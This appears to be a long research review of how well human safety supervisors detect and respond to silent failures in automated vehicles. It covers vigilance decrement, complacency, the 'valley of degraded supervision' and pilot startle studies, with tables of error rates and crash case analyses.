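Accurately predicting when drivers will respond doesn't show whether they will avoid a crash. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a model based on accumulating surprise generally matched people's median response times to within 0.2 seconds in two traffic conflicts. In one, another vehicle approached a stop line without slowing. The model braked and steered slightly, but this did little to reduce the risk, and both the model and the human drivers often crashed.

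### Sharing the steering with the automation

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied a silent failure in which a car steered towards a motorcycle. They were interested in meaningful human control, the principle that people should keep enough control over an automated system to be responsible for what it does. The 24 drivers, who were students and researchers aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual-reality headset in a fixed simulator.

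The simulated car travelled at a constant 50 km/h and overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The drivers could steer but not brake. In each of eight automated drives, the car was on course to hit a motorcycle from the side unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

The experiment compared two ways of combining human and automated steering. With shared control, the driver and the automation could push on the wheel at the same time. With traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually resumed after the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

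George and colleagues measured response time from when the automation's force on the wheel began to rise quickly. Drivers responded sooner with shared control than with traded control, by an average of 1.33 standard deviations, and had more time to spare before a collision with the motorcycle. However, the researchers counted a response under shared control when the driver and the automation pushed against each other, and under traded control when the driver took authority from the automation. A driver who merely held the wheel still as it began to turn might have been counted as responding early under shared control, so the measurement may account for part of the difference.

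Drivers tended to report more control in the drives where they reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A supervisor's sense of being in control is therefore a poor guide to how promptly they act. The researchers have no settled explanation, but a late reaction may require a larger correction, which would make the driver feel more involved.

George and colleagues don't report what share of drivers hit the motorcycle or how much time the drivers had to avoid it. They present their findings as preliminary evidence for a way of evaluating control, because their sample was small and uniform.

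### Milder effects when a request comes first

Later test-track experiments found more favourable results for how people drive after a period of automation. In *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), 17 people followed another car until it moved aside to reveal road works marked out with cones. They met the cones three times: once while driving manually, once after a short automated drive and once after a longer one. In the automated drives, the car asked them to take over 5 to 6 seconds before the cones appeared. Everyone took over, nobody hit anything, and they drove through about as well as they had when driving manually throughout. The automated drives lasted less than 15 minutes, so the result may not hold after several hours.

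*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) provides a closer comparison with the 28% crash rate. Drivers again followed a car that swerved to reveal a stationary object. This time the automation issued a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before they would reach the object, and nobody crashed. These experiments and further tests on public roads did not confirm the severe delays and poor driving that simulator studies had reported after automated driving.

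These results from real cars are good evidence that an early takeover request can prevent most of the trouble. But every driver in these later experiments received a request before the hazard appeared, so the results don't show that people handle silent failures well. Pipkorn also concludes that findings about automation that issues takeover requests don't necessarily apply to automation that drivers must supervise.

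The timing of the request also helps to explain why simulator studies found larger effects. In several of them, the request and the hazard appeared together. Drivers using the automation had to look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch the automation off, while drivers in the manual comparison group could steer at once. The drivers using automation would be slower even if they understood the situation just as well. On the test track, drivers completed these preparations before they could see the hazard.

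In the 2020 thesis, Pipkorn considered this a more likely explanation than the difference between a simulator and a real car. The 2022 thesis treats both the test environment and assumptions about what the automation can do as relevant. The track experiments differed from the earlier simulator studies in several ways, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

A silent failure is more dangerous when the supervisor's hands are in their lap, because moving them to the wheel uses up time they need to respond. Even after an early request to take over, drivers on public roads looked at the road less than usual for up to 15 seconds.

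### Error rates and time budgets

The crash rate on the test track was more than 100 times the rate of road exits that Mole and colleagues observed. Automation complacency, or reduced checking of automation that has worked well so far, probably accounts for part of the difference. Most drivers on the track had seen no faults for half an hour, while drivers in Mole and colleagues' study met a new one in every trial. Having less time to react can't explain the difference, because the most severe fault in that study left drivers less time than the object on the track did.

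The two groups also had to judge different things. In the simulator, the car was plainly doing something wrong when it drifted towards the edge of the road. On the track, the car was still driving smoothly in its lane, and the driver had to predict that it wouldn't avoid the object. People supervising an early prototype that needs frequent correction may be more like the simulator drivers, while those supervising a mature system that rarely fails may be more like the track drivers.

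The table shows the error rates alongside the approximate time budgets. For the steering faults, the budget is the time until the car would leave the road or lane, minus the half-second the researchers allowed for turning the car. For the object on the track, the budget is the time until impact minus one second, because everyone who avoided the object was steering by then.

| Experiment | Time budget | Error | Share |
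|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues, 19 simulator drivers | 1.7 to 19 s | Left the road | 0.25% of trials |
| Same model, simulated drivers | 1.5 s | Took over too late | 1.3%, or 4.4% with the memory task |
| Same model, milder faults | Over 3.5 s | Took over too late | About 0.5%, or 1.5% with the memory task |
| Same model, 1 s of added delay | 1.1 s and 2.2 s | Took over too late | Over 75% |
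| Pipkorn and colleagues, 76 drivers on a track | 2 s from the object's reappearance, or 10 s from the first view | Hit the object | 28% of drivers |
| Slow drift on the same track, 16 of those drivers | Unclear; the car corrected itself after 8 to 18 s | Never steered back | 38% of drivers |
| George and colleagues, 24 simulator drivers | Not reported | Hit the motorcycle | Not reported |
| For comparison: Pipkorn, object on a track after a takeover request | 8 s or 17 s from the request | Hit the object | None |

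Combining these figures into one rate would be misleading because the rate would depend on how many trials the researchers chose to run, which has nothing to do with how well people supervise cars. The nine road exits in the simulator and the 21 collisions on the track add up to 30 bad outcomes in about 3,700 failures, or 0.8%. If Mole and colleagues had run half as many trials with the same results, the combined rate would have been 1.3%.

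The errors, which include leaving an empty simulated road, hitting a garbage bag and ignoring a slow drift, would also have very different consequences in traffic. Three rows of the table describe simulated drivers, whose results depend on the model's assumptions. The error rates also don't consistently fall as the available time increases. With roughly 1 to 2 seconds available, they range from 1.3% for simulated drivers who expect a fault to more than 75% for the same drivers with an extra second of delay.

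## Why do people notice less as the automation gets better?

People detect fewer rare events the longer they keep watch. They also check less often on automation that has always worked, and they lose track of a task they no longer perform themselves. Experiments support all three effects, but mostly with failures that come minutes apart, whereas a mature test vehicle may go weeks without one. If supervision worsens faster than the software improves, a test programme can become more dangerous as the software matures.

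Koopman gives the example of a car that has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row and drives through the next. If it had missed half of them, the supervisor would have been ready to brake at every sign. After hours of watching, a supervisor may not notice the thousandth sign. Another may see it but not check whether the car is slowing, because it always has. A third may notice that the car isn't slowing but respond badly, because they haven't kept track of its speed or of a van close behind.

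### Detecting rare events over a long watch

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people keep watch for faint or infrequent signals, as radar operators must. In the best-known experiments, they watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews the research that followed and reports that detection declines mostly in the first 15 minutes, then levels off for the next 30 to 90. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement. It doesn't depend on trust in a machine, since the people watching the dial had no automation to rely on.

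In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible, because even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. The evidence from driving supports a milder claim. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had volunteers monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) gives a decline of up to 21% for a follow-up experiment. These are serious losses, but most drivers were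 still detecting hazards after 40 minutes.

Supervisors on the road may wait much longer for something to do. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one partially automated vehicle that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. If detection falls mostly in the first 15 minutes, nearly all of the decline would happen before the supervisor is needed, and a break every half hour would come too late to prevent it.

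Researchers disagree about why attention fails. McWilliams and Ward describe drivers who have too little to do and whose attention fades or drifts to unrelated thoughts. In several of the experiments they review, drivers rated automated driving as less work than manual driving. But Greenlee and colleagues' volunteers found the monitoring demanding and stressful. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, also describe earlier findings on workload as mixed. The results may differ because Greenlee's volunteers had to keep searching for hazards, while a driver who merely sits behind the wheel can stop looking. Feeling busy may therefore be a sign that a supervisor is doing the job properly.

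*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured drivers' attention through their brain responses. Drivers lost some attention soon after the automation took over, so time is not the only cause. The paper attributes this early loss to the low demands of the task. Attention also fell after prolonged driving, whether or not the car was automated.

### Checking less on automation that works

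Automation complacency depends on what the person has learned to expect. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested complacency with 24 adults in a simple computer flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected most malfunctions. When the software missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

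Each 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the software caught the same share in every block, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between those two rates every 10 minutes. People whose software switched rates soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose software kept a constant rate detected far fewer, and the gap grew over the session.

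In the constant group, the poor software missed seven malfunctions in each block and the good software missed two, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many of these misses people caught. This counts somewhat against the idea that supervision gets steadily worse as automation improves, though each group had so few people that the experiment could have missed a real difference. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency to become complacent, cites other work in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working without automation.

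Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran a larger version with 40 participants (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993) and found that the effect appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and the software's reliability made no difference. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also links complacency to manual tasks competing with the automated one for attention. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which occurs even when people have only one thing to watch.

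A safety supervisor is supposed to have only one task, but that may not be enough to prevent complacency. Although a narrow reading of these experiments suggests that a supervisor who isn't typing notes or talking to a colleague should be safe, the test-track drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment had no other task, and 28% of them hit the object. Failures in the flight simulation came every few minutes, so people who were watching only the gauges had constant evidence that the software could fail, whereas the track drivers had seen almost no such evidence.

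People are also less likely to notice when automation fails to act than when it acts wrongly. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when they were busier. In an autonomous vehicle, a miss corresponds to driving on towards an undetected pedestrian, and a false alarm to braking for nothing.

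### Losing track of a task you no longer do

An attentive and sceptical supervisor can still be unprepared to take over. Bainbridge describes control-room operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. People who control a process by hand build up a working picture of it and can predict what will happen next. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation must act on minimal information until they have had time to check and think. A supervisor in example (a) has 1.7 seconds to start braking, which is too short to do either.

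Researchers call this being "out of the loop." Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested it with a navigation task. People who had left more of the task to the automation had poorer situation awareness and did worse when it failed and they had to take over. They reported about the same workload as the others. They had no competing task, so divided attention doesn't easily explain the result.

Drivers can even lose track of whether the automation is on. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues studied video of the 12 Tesla drivers whose takeover times Eriksson and colleagues had measured on English motorways. Four of them mistook the car's mode at least once. One driver, curious whether the car would take an exit, kept both hands hovering near the wheel. A slight touch had switched the automation off, but the driver kept supervising the car, unaware that nobody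 was steering. These were ordinary drivers new to the system, and a trained supervisor would probably make this mistake less often. But Banks and colleagues point out that the drivers were alert and motivated to stay in control.

Automation can improve both by failing less often and by doing more of the task. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation in fields such as process control and aviation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a correlation.

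| Outcome as automation did more of the task | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it failed. The results for workload and situation awareness varied widely. In two experiments, people reported a much higher workload with more automation. Situation awareness improved in one of those two experiments and in a third.

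The effect on recovery seemed much stronger, with a correlation of −0.90, when the automation went from giving people information to choosing actions for them. That figure comes from only two experiments, but it matters here because an automated vehicle chooses and carries out its own actions. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection criteria for the 18 experiments reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex real work. Most of the participants were students. The correlations also use only the rank order of the results, so they don't show how many failures a supervisor would miss.

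### The first failure

People often respond especially badly the first time automation fails after a long period of perfect operation, which researchers call a first-failure effect. All three mechanisms can contribute to it, because the person has had a long watch, no reason for doubt and no recent practice. After a failure, people's expectations change. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes of Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 experiment, the people who had been missing its failures improved, although they never caught up with the other group.

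Averages over many failures hide this effect. If people missed 30% of first failures and 2% of later ones, the average miss rate in an experiment with 20 failures per person would be 3.4%. That average would be useful for a supervisor whose vehicle fails every hour, but too low by a factor of about nine for someone meeting the first failure in months.

In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), participants worked in a simulated air traffic control task where automation detected and resolved all but one of the conflicts between aircraft. Their trust in the automation rose over time until that failure. They were better at detecting it if the researchers had told them to expect low reliability at that point, so expectations made a difference even though nobody had yet experienced a failure.

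### The valley of degraded supervision

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) applies this problem to test programmes. It divides the development of an automated vehicle into five regions by how often the vehicle fails.

| Region | How the automation fails | What to expect of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every few seconds, dangerously | Should end the test, because the vehicle isn't ready for public roads |
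| 2 | Fairly often, but it works most of the time | Probably attentive; may choose a poor response or grow tired |
| 3 | Infrequently | May lose focus and respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Very infrequently, and it usually detects its own failures | Can manage with less attention if warnings come early enough |
| 5 | Essentially never | Has the same duty but should never need to act; hard to evaluate |

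Koopman and Osyk call region 3 the valley of degraded supervision. Failures there are still common enough to be dangerous but too rare to keep a supervisor alert. Koopman and Osyk argue that a company should tighten its requirements for supervisors between regions 2 and 3, even though it may be tempted to relax them as the software improves.

Their argument rests on a simple product:

unmitigated failures per mile = automation failures per mile × supervisor failure probability

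The supervisor failure probability is the share of automation failures needing intervention in which the supervisor does not prevent the harm. The following numbers are hypothetical.

| Automation failures | Share the supervisor misses | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 0.1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 5,000 miles | 10% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| 1 per million miles | 50% | 1 per 2 million miles |

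Over a million miles of testing, the vehicle with the worst software would cause 10 harmful events, the middle one 20 and the best one 0.5. The middle vehicle's software fails 50 times less often than the worst one's, but its supervisor misses 100 times as large a share of the failures, so it would cause twice as many harmful events. The best vehicle is the safest even though its supervisor misses half of its failures.

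A valley, where better software makes testing more dangerous, appears only if the supervisor's probability of missing a failure rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If that probability rose only with the square root of the distance between failures, making failures 50 times rarer would raise it from 0.1% to about 0.7%, and harm would fall to one event per 700,000 miles. Every improvement in the software would still make testing safer, even though the supervisor was getting worse. Any valley must also end somewhere, because the probability of missing a failure can't exceed 100%.

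Supervisors can also miss a larger share of failures as the software improves, even when they are just as attentive. Bloomfield and colleagues observed that the failures that remain in later software tend to be the hardest to detect. The product also leaves out harm that supervisors cause themselves, for example by braking hard when the automation was driving correctly.

### Which parts of the curve have researchers measured?

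Researchers have measured how people perform only when failures are frequent. With the more reliable software in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 experiment, people had to catch a failure every five minutes on average, in which time a car at 60 mph covers 5 miles. Victor and colleagues' drivers met the object after driving for half an hour at up to 70 km/h, so they had covered at most about 22 miles. Both distances are shorter than the 100 miles between failures in the first row of the example.

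At 60 mph, a full-time supervisor would take about two weeks (83 hours) to cover 5,000 miles and more than eight years to cover a million. No laboratory experiment can run that long to observe a failure. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) note in *Near-Perfect Automation* that researchers rarely study near-perfect automation, although people will rely on it where the stakes are high. Koopman and Osyk drew their curves from hypothetical data, so the depth of the valley and where it begins and ends are conjecture.

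The closest driving experiments are short. McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers on vigilance in partially automated cars. Only two used real roads, and no drive lasted more than an hour. Nine of the papers include an experiment with just one critical event per drive, which can show a first-failure effect but not how one person's performance declines from event to event.

We also can't plot the error rates from Mole and colleagues' simulator and the test track on one curve, because the tasks and the time to respond differed. The track result suggests that the example's 10% is not too pessimistic. If failures occurred once every 5,000 miles and supervisors missed 28% of them, they would fail to prevent harm about once every 18,000 miles.

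It is unclear whether professional supervisors would do better or worse than study participants. According to the website Visual Expert, the losses would probably be larger in everyday driving, because participants know they are being tested and often have a safety driver beside them. Supervisors may also know that their employer is watching, but they have to stay attentive for months.

### Could attention management or careful selection flatten it?

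To counter complacency, Koopman proposes attention management, in which a camera-based system would track the supervisor's gaze and alertness, help them stay engaged, and slow or stop the vehicle if they didn't respond. In the example, even an imperfect system would make the middle vehicle safer than the early one, and so remove the valley, if it cut the share of missed failures in the middle row from 10% to below 5%.

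Existing systems monitor where supervisors look, which is easier to measure than their attention to the automation. The reminders on the test track stopped drivers from looking away for long, but many still crashed. Gaze tracking can confirm that a supervisor is looking at a stop sign, but it can't show whether they doubt that the car will stop.

Drivers can also miss or misunderstand warnings. The car in Banks and colleagues' study displayed a message after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel, and 11 of the 12 drivers triggered it at least once. Seven of the 20 messages escalated to a sound after another 15 seconds. One driver missed the message, was confused by the sound and held the wheel only when the safety driver intervened, after 77 seconds. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* points out that drivers can also easily cheat systems that sense force on the wheel by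 hanging an object on it. A company can forbid its supervisors to do this and check recordings for it, which a carmaker can't easily do with its customers.

Selecting better people seems less promising. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites findings of complacency in both experts and novices. Onnasch and colleagues included three experiments with experts in their combined analysis. Expertise didn't noticeably change the pattern, though three experiments are too few to rule out a benefit. Selection might remove the worst candidates, but Mole and colleagues' results suggest that even quick people would sometimes respond slowly.

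Changing what supervisors expect has better experimental support. Bowden and colleagues' participants caught the single failure more often when they expected low reliability, and Parasuraman and colleagues' participants stayed alert when reliability kept changing. A developer could tell supervisors which manoeuvres a new software version handles less well. It could also deliberately cause failures under controlled conditions (fault injection), so that supervisors see failures more often than the software produces them. Neither experiment involved driving, so we don't yet know how much this would help supervisors on the road.

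## Why do people take the wrong action under surprise?

A supervisor who notices a failure in time can still press the wrong pedal, swerve into another car or switch off software that was handling the problem. Experiments on airline pilots suggest that such errors come less from being startled than from misunderstanding what is happening or having too little time to correct that misunderstanding. Pilots are a useful comparison because they are also trained professionals who monitor automation, but they usually have longer to act. Nobody appears to have published measurements of startle in supervisors.

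### Startle, arousal and surprise

Startle is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a bang or a jolt. Surprise is the mental reaction to an event that contradicts what a person expected. Either can occur alone. Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, gives the example of a lightning strike during a thunderstorm, which startles a pilot even though lightning is expected. A confusing technical fault can surprise a pilot without startling them.

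The startle reflex begins 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus. Typically within 100 milliseconds, the eyes blink, the shoulders rise, the elbows bend and the fingers curl (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*). In principle, these movements could disturb the steering if the supervisor is holding the wheel. The supervisor doesn't choose them, because consciously processing a new stimulus takes more than half a second.

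If the person then sees a real threat, the body stays aroused. The heart and breathing speed up, adrenaline enters the blood, and attention shifts from the person's plans to whatever seems threatening. If there is no threat, the arousal subsides. Landman cites research from the 1960s and 1970s in which a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' ability to track a target for at least 30 seconds. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) describes impairment lasting up to 30 seconds after a severe startle. In either case, the impairment could last longer than the time a supervisor has to respond.

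Surprise lasts until the person works out what is going on, which may take a moment or may never happen.

### How a wrong idea survives

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, combined earlier research on startle and surprise into one model. It centres on the frame, their term for a person's current explanation of a situation. Pilots build frames from experience and use them to decide where to look, what to expect and what to do. While events fit the frame, pilots can act quickly and with little effort.

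A pilot is surprised when what they perceive differs enough from their frame, which is their understanding of the situation. People easily miss faint signs of something they consider unlikely. Once surprised, a pilot can dismiss the sign as a misperception, add detail to the frame or replace it. People tend to avoid replacing the frame, perhaps to save effort.

In example (a), the supervisor's frame is that the car has detected the obstacle and will brake. When the car doesn't slow down, the supervisor may think they misjudged the distance, or that this version of the software brakes late. Both explanations fit the frame, and considering them uses up part of the 1.7 seconds available. The supervisor will brake only after considering that the car hasn't detected the obstacle.

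According to Landman, stress reduces working memory, makes people worse at switching between tasks and pushes them towards simple, familiar solutions. In the model, startle therefore makes a wrong frame harder to replace, but a frame can be wrong without startle. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, also warns that startled or surprised pilots may abandon well-learned procedures for the first thing that comes to mind.

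Landman applies the model to a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane in 2013. The aircraft began to climb unexpectedly because the crew had selected an autopilot mode by mistake, and they disconnected the autopilot. A few minutes later, the aircraft banked left because the rudder was slightly deflected and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew noticed the bank but blamed the autopilot again, and took 80 seconds to realise it was off. The autopilot had been the right explanation for the climb, which probably made it the easiest one to recall.

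### What airline pilots do in simulators

Martin and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator of a jet they were qualified to fly. The pilots were descending through cloud towards a runway they wouldn't be able to see in time, so they would have to climb away at a set height. The researchers startled them 40 feet above that height with what Landman describes as a fire alarm and a loud explosion.

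Five pilots responded normally and six were slightly delayed. The other seven either climbed away impulsively or responded very late. Three pilots descended below 100 feet above the ground, and two continued to land from severely unstable approaches. The seven pilots' errors varied greatly in seriousness, since climbing away at once was the right manoeuvre performed slightly early. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of startle, because an explosion and a fire alarm give a pilot something to think about too.

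Some people fail to act. Martin and colleagues describe a captain who began to abandon a take-off by closing the throttles, then stared straight ahead without braking. The aircraft ran off the runway at 70 knots and two people died. Airline pilots interviewed about 45 emergencies recalled some denial of the danger in 15, though it was generally brief. These are survivors' recollections, so the one-in-three figure can't serve as an error rate.

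Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, separated the effect of surprise from that of task difficulty. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from aerodynamic stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. The researchers told the pilot when one of the stalls would happen. Before the other, they said the next part of the experiment was about spatial disorientation, and asked the pilot to read a sickness scale beside the throttles just as the stall began.

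| Step in the recovery | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the nose down before anything else | 16 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 pilots |
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Pushed down promptly and for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 | 3 |

Response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, partly because the pilots looked away at the sickness scale. Surprise made them depart from a procedure they had just practised, but all 20 recovered both times without a dramatic loss of height. Many also missed steps when they expected the stall, so Landman and colleagues can't rule out that fuller training would have protected them.

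Other experiments support the same conclusion but have weaker controls. Landman cites one by Schroeder and colleagues in which 78% of pilots made errors recovering from an unexpected stall, although they had applied the procedure many times before. The experiment had no expected stall for comparison. Casner and colleagues found that 18 pilots responded more slowly and less accurately to surprise events than to expected ones. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* points out that Casner's team took no physiological measurements, so startle may have contributed.

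Startle plays a larger role in the newest experiment. Chen and colleagues had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a blank display. While flying, the pilots heard numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even, a task that measured their spare mental capacity. Afterwards they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

Pilots reacted 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the startle scale, while surprise had no significant effect of its own. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would therefore add about 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels 3.5 metres. Handling an engine failure had a larger effect, slowing reactions by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise. These figures are averages over 28 seconds, and pilots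 were slowest immediately after the event. They measure reactions in the number task, not whether the pilots flew the aircraft correctly.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the surprising events in their experiment may have been too simple to require much rethinking. More experienced pilots slowed down less, but the experiment can't show whether experience was the reason.

People can also act wrongly before startle has had time to confuse them. In two experiments in Landman's thesis, non-pilots were misled about which way an aircraft was tilted, then had to level it using the instruments. Their false expectation led some to roll the wrong way, and Landman concludes that they did so too quickly to have been overwhelmed by startle or surprise.

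### TransAsia flight 235

On 4 February 2015, a twin-propeller ATR 72 took off from Taipei with 58 people on board. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *TransAsia Airways*, one engine went idle 37 seconds after take-off. The right propeller had feathered, meaning its blades had turned edge-on to the air and no longer pulled the aircraft forward. The left engine was still working, but the pilot flying shut it down 46 seconds after the right propeller feathered, according to AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015).

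The aircraft stalled and crashed into a river, killing 43 people. Eight seconds before impact, the captain recognised the mistake and said, "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle" (South China Morning Post, *Pilot in crashed TransAsia flight shut down plane’s only working engine*).

The investigators' account points to a wrong diagnosis, though the remark could also describe a slip of the hand, in which a pilot means to move one lever and moves the other. AIN's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016) says the final report blamed the pilots' failure to identify the fault and respond properly, along with weak oversight of the airline. The original fault was probably an intermittent failure in the unit that automatically feathers the propeller. Investigators said a correct response could have prevented the crash, according to AVweb's *TransAsia ATR-72 Stalled After Engine Failure*.

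Startle may have contributed, since the first 30 seconds after the failure fall within the period when a severe startle can impair thinking. But the captain had previously failed a simulator check, and Gulf Times quotes the final report on the captain's "continued difficulties" with emergencies in training. A plainer explanation is that someone who struggles to diagnose engine failures in a simulator might make the same mistake in the air without being unusually startled. Another experienced captain was in the right-hand seat, but this did not prevent the mistake.

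DW compares the mistake with the 1989 crash near Kegworth in England, where pilots also shut down the wrong engine. The Flight Safety Foundation reports an experiment on startled crews in which correctly identifying the problem best predicted success at high altitude. Time management was a significant predictor at low altitude.

The TransAsia crew had 46 seconds, far longer than most supervisors would have. That was enough time to compare the two engines, but they chose the wrong one and removed the thrust that was keeping them in the air. A supervisor in traffic can make an equally serious mistake within a second or two and have no time to reverse it.

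### Pressing the wrong pedal

A driver can understand the situation correctly and intend to brake, but press the accelerator by mistake. In the 1980s, the psychologist Richard Schmidt used this kind of error to explain reports of cars that accelerated by themselves while their brakes seemed to fail.

*Braking bad*, an opinion article, attributes pedal errors to small random variations in nerve and muscle activity, which make every movement slightly different from the one intended, just as a skilled basketball player sometimes misses a free throw. Occasionally the variation is large enough for the foot to hit the accelerator instead of the brake, especially if the driver is sitting slightly out of line. The car surges forward, and the driver, who believes the foot is on the brake, presses harder.

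In this account, surprise comes after the first mistake and helps to keep it going, but doesn't cause it. In terms of Landman's model, the driver keeps the frame "I am braking" and concludes that the brakes have failed. Drivers in this position typically don't switch off the ignition or shift to neutral.

Human Kinetics' *The farmers market*, a textbook case study, reports that many of Schmidt's cases involved drivers who were less familiar than usual with the vehicle, and that the error was more common just after starting the car. Supervisors probably know their vehicles well, but a supervisor whose foot has rested on the floor for an hour has to find the pedal from an unpractised position, much like a driver who has just sat down. Whether this raises the error rate is untested.

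Crash records don't show how often drivers miss the brake in an emergency either, because a count of wrong-pedal crashes gives no rate unless someone also counts the emergencies. Safety Research & Strategies (2012), a critic of the US road safety regulator's work on unintended acceleration, objected that the work offered mostly raw numbers instead of rates. The Mineta drivers who accelerated while believing they had braked aren't clear evidence of missing the brake, because a false memory doesn't prove that they had meant to press it.

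### Steering, braking and switching off

Sudden, large steering movements are the error most easily linked to startle. When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected in 2009, the pilot flying immediately made strong pitch and roll inputs. Landman suggests from this that the pilot may have been startled as well as surprised.

In a car, a large movement isn't needed to steer too much. For a given angle of the front wheels, sideways acceleration rises roughly with the square of speed. A turn of the wheel that produces 2 m/s² at 40 mph would produce about

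2 × (70/40)² = 6.1 m/s²

at 70 mph. If the driver holds it for half a second, the car moves 0.25 metres sideways at 40 mph but 0.77 metres at 70 mph. At the higher speed it is then almost at the lane line and moving sideways at 3 m/s. Tyre slip makes a real car somewhat less responsive than this, but a supervisor who reacts with a movement learned at low speed could still end up in the next lane.

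The crash rate was 44% in a deliberately difficult scenario tested by Schnebelen and colleagues, and most collisions were with a car in the next lane. This is the closest figure for how often people swerve into other vehicles. Those drivers had received a takeover request, so their errors reflect poor knowledge of the traffic at least as much as surprise.

Braking can be the wrong choice too. In example (a), a supervisor who begins to brake after 2.0 seconds hits the obstacle at 19 mph. When braking begins, the car is still one second from the obstacle, and steering at 5 m/s² would move it 2 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds, just enough to clear a narrow obstacle. Straightening up at the same rate would carry it another 2 metres sideways. If that space is occupied, a 19 mph impact may be the better outcome. Researchers therefore can't score braking as an error without knowing what was in the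 next lane and whether the supervisor could have known it.

The supervisor can also intervene unnecessarily. Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn that drivers may switch automation off without fully understanding the situation. The person must then handle both the original hazard and any task the software was performing in the background, as the Brisbane crew did when they lost the autopilot's correction for the rudder. A test driver's takeover preceded the 2018 collision between a Waymo car and a motorcycle. The frequency of such errors is hard to establish because, once a person takes over, nobody can directly observe what the software would have done.

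### Does startle explain supervisors' errors?

The closest studies of automated vehicles did not measure the startle reflex. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving (2020)* found that skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, increased significantly when drivers received a takeover request. That indicates arousal, which a demanding task can produce without any startle. Brandebusemeyer recorded heart and skin reactions in 37 passengers of an automated vehicle that braked abruptly, but the passengers were not supervising it. Wang and colleagues studied silent failures, but they compared when drivers' mental processing peaked with when the drivers began preparing to move.

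Many silent failures also aren't startling. In example (a), the car drives on smoothly, with no bang, jolt or alarm. Landman notes that slowly developing threats can cause stress and surprise without startle. Startle is a more plausible explanation when the vehicle swerves or brakes violently, or when a loud warning sounds.

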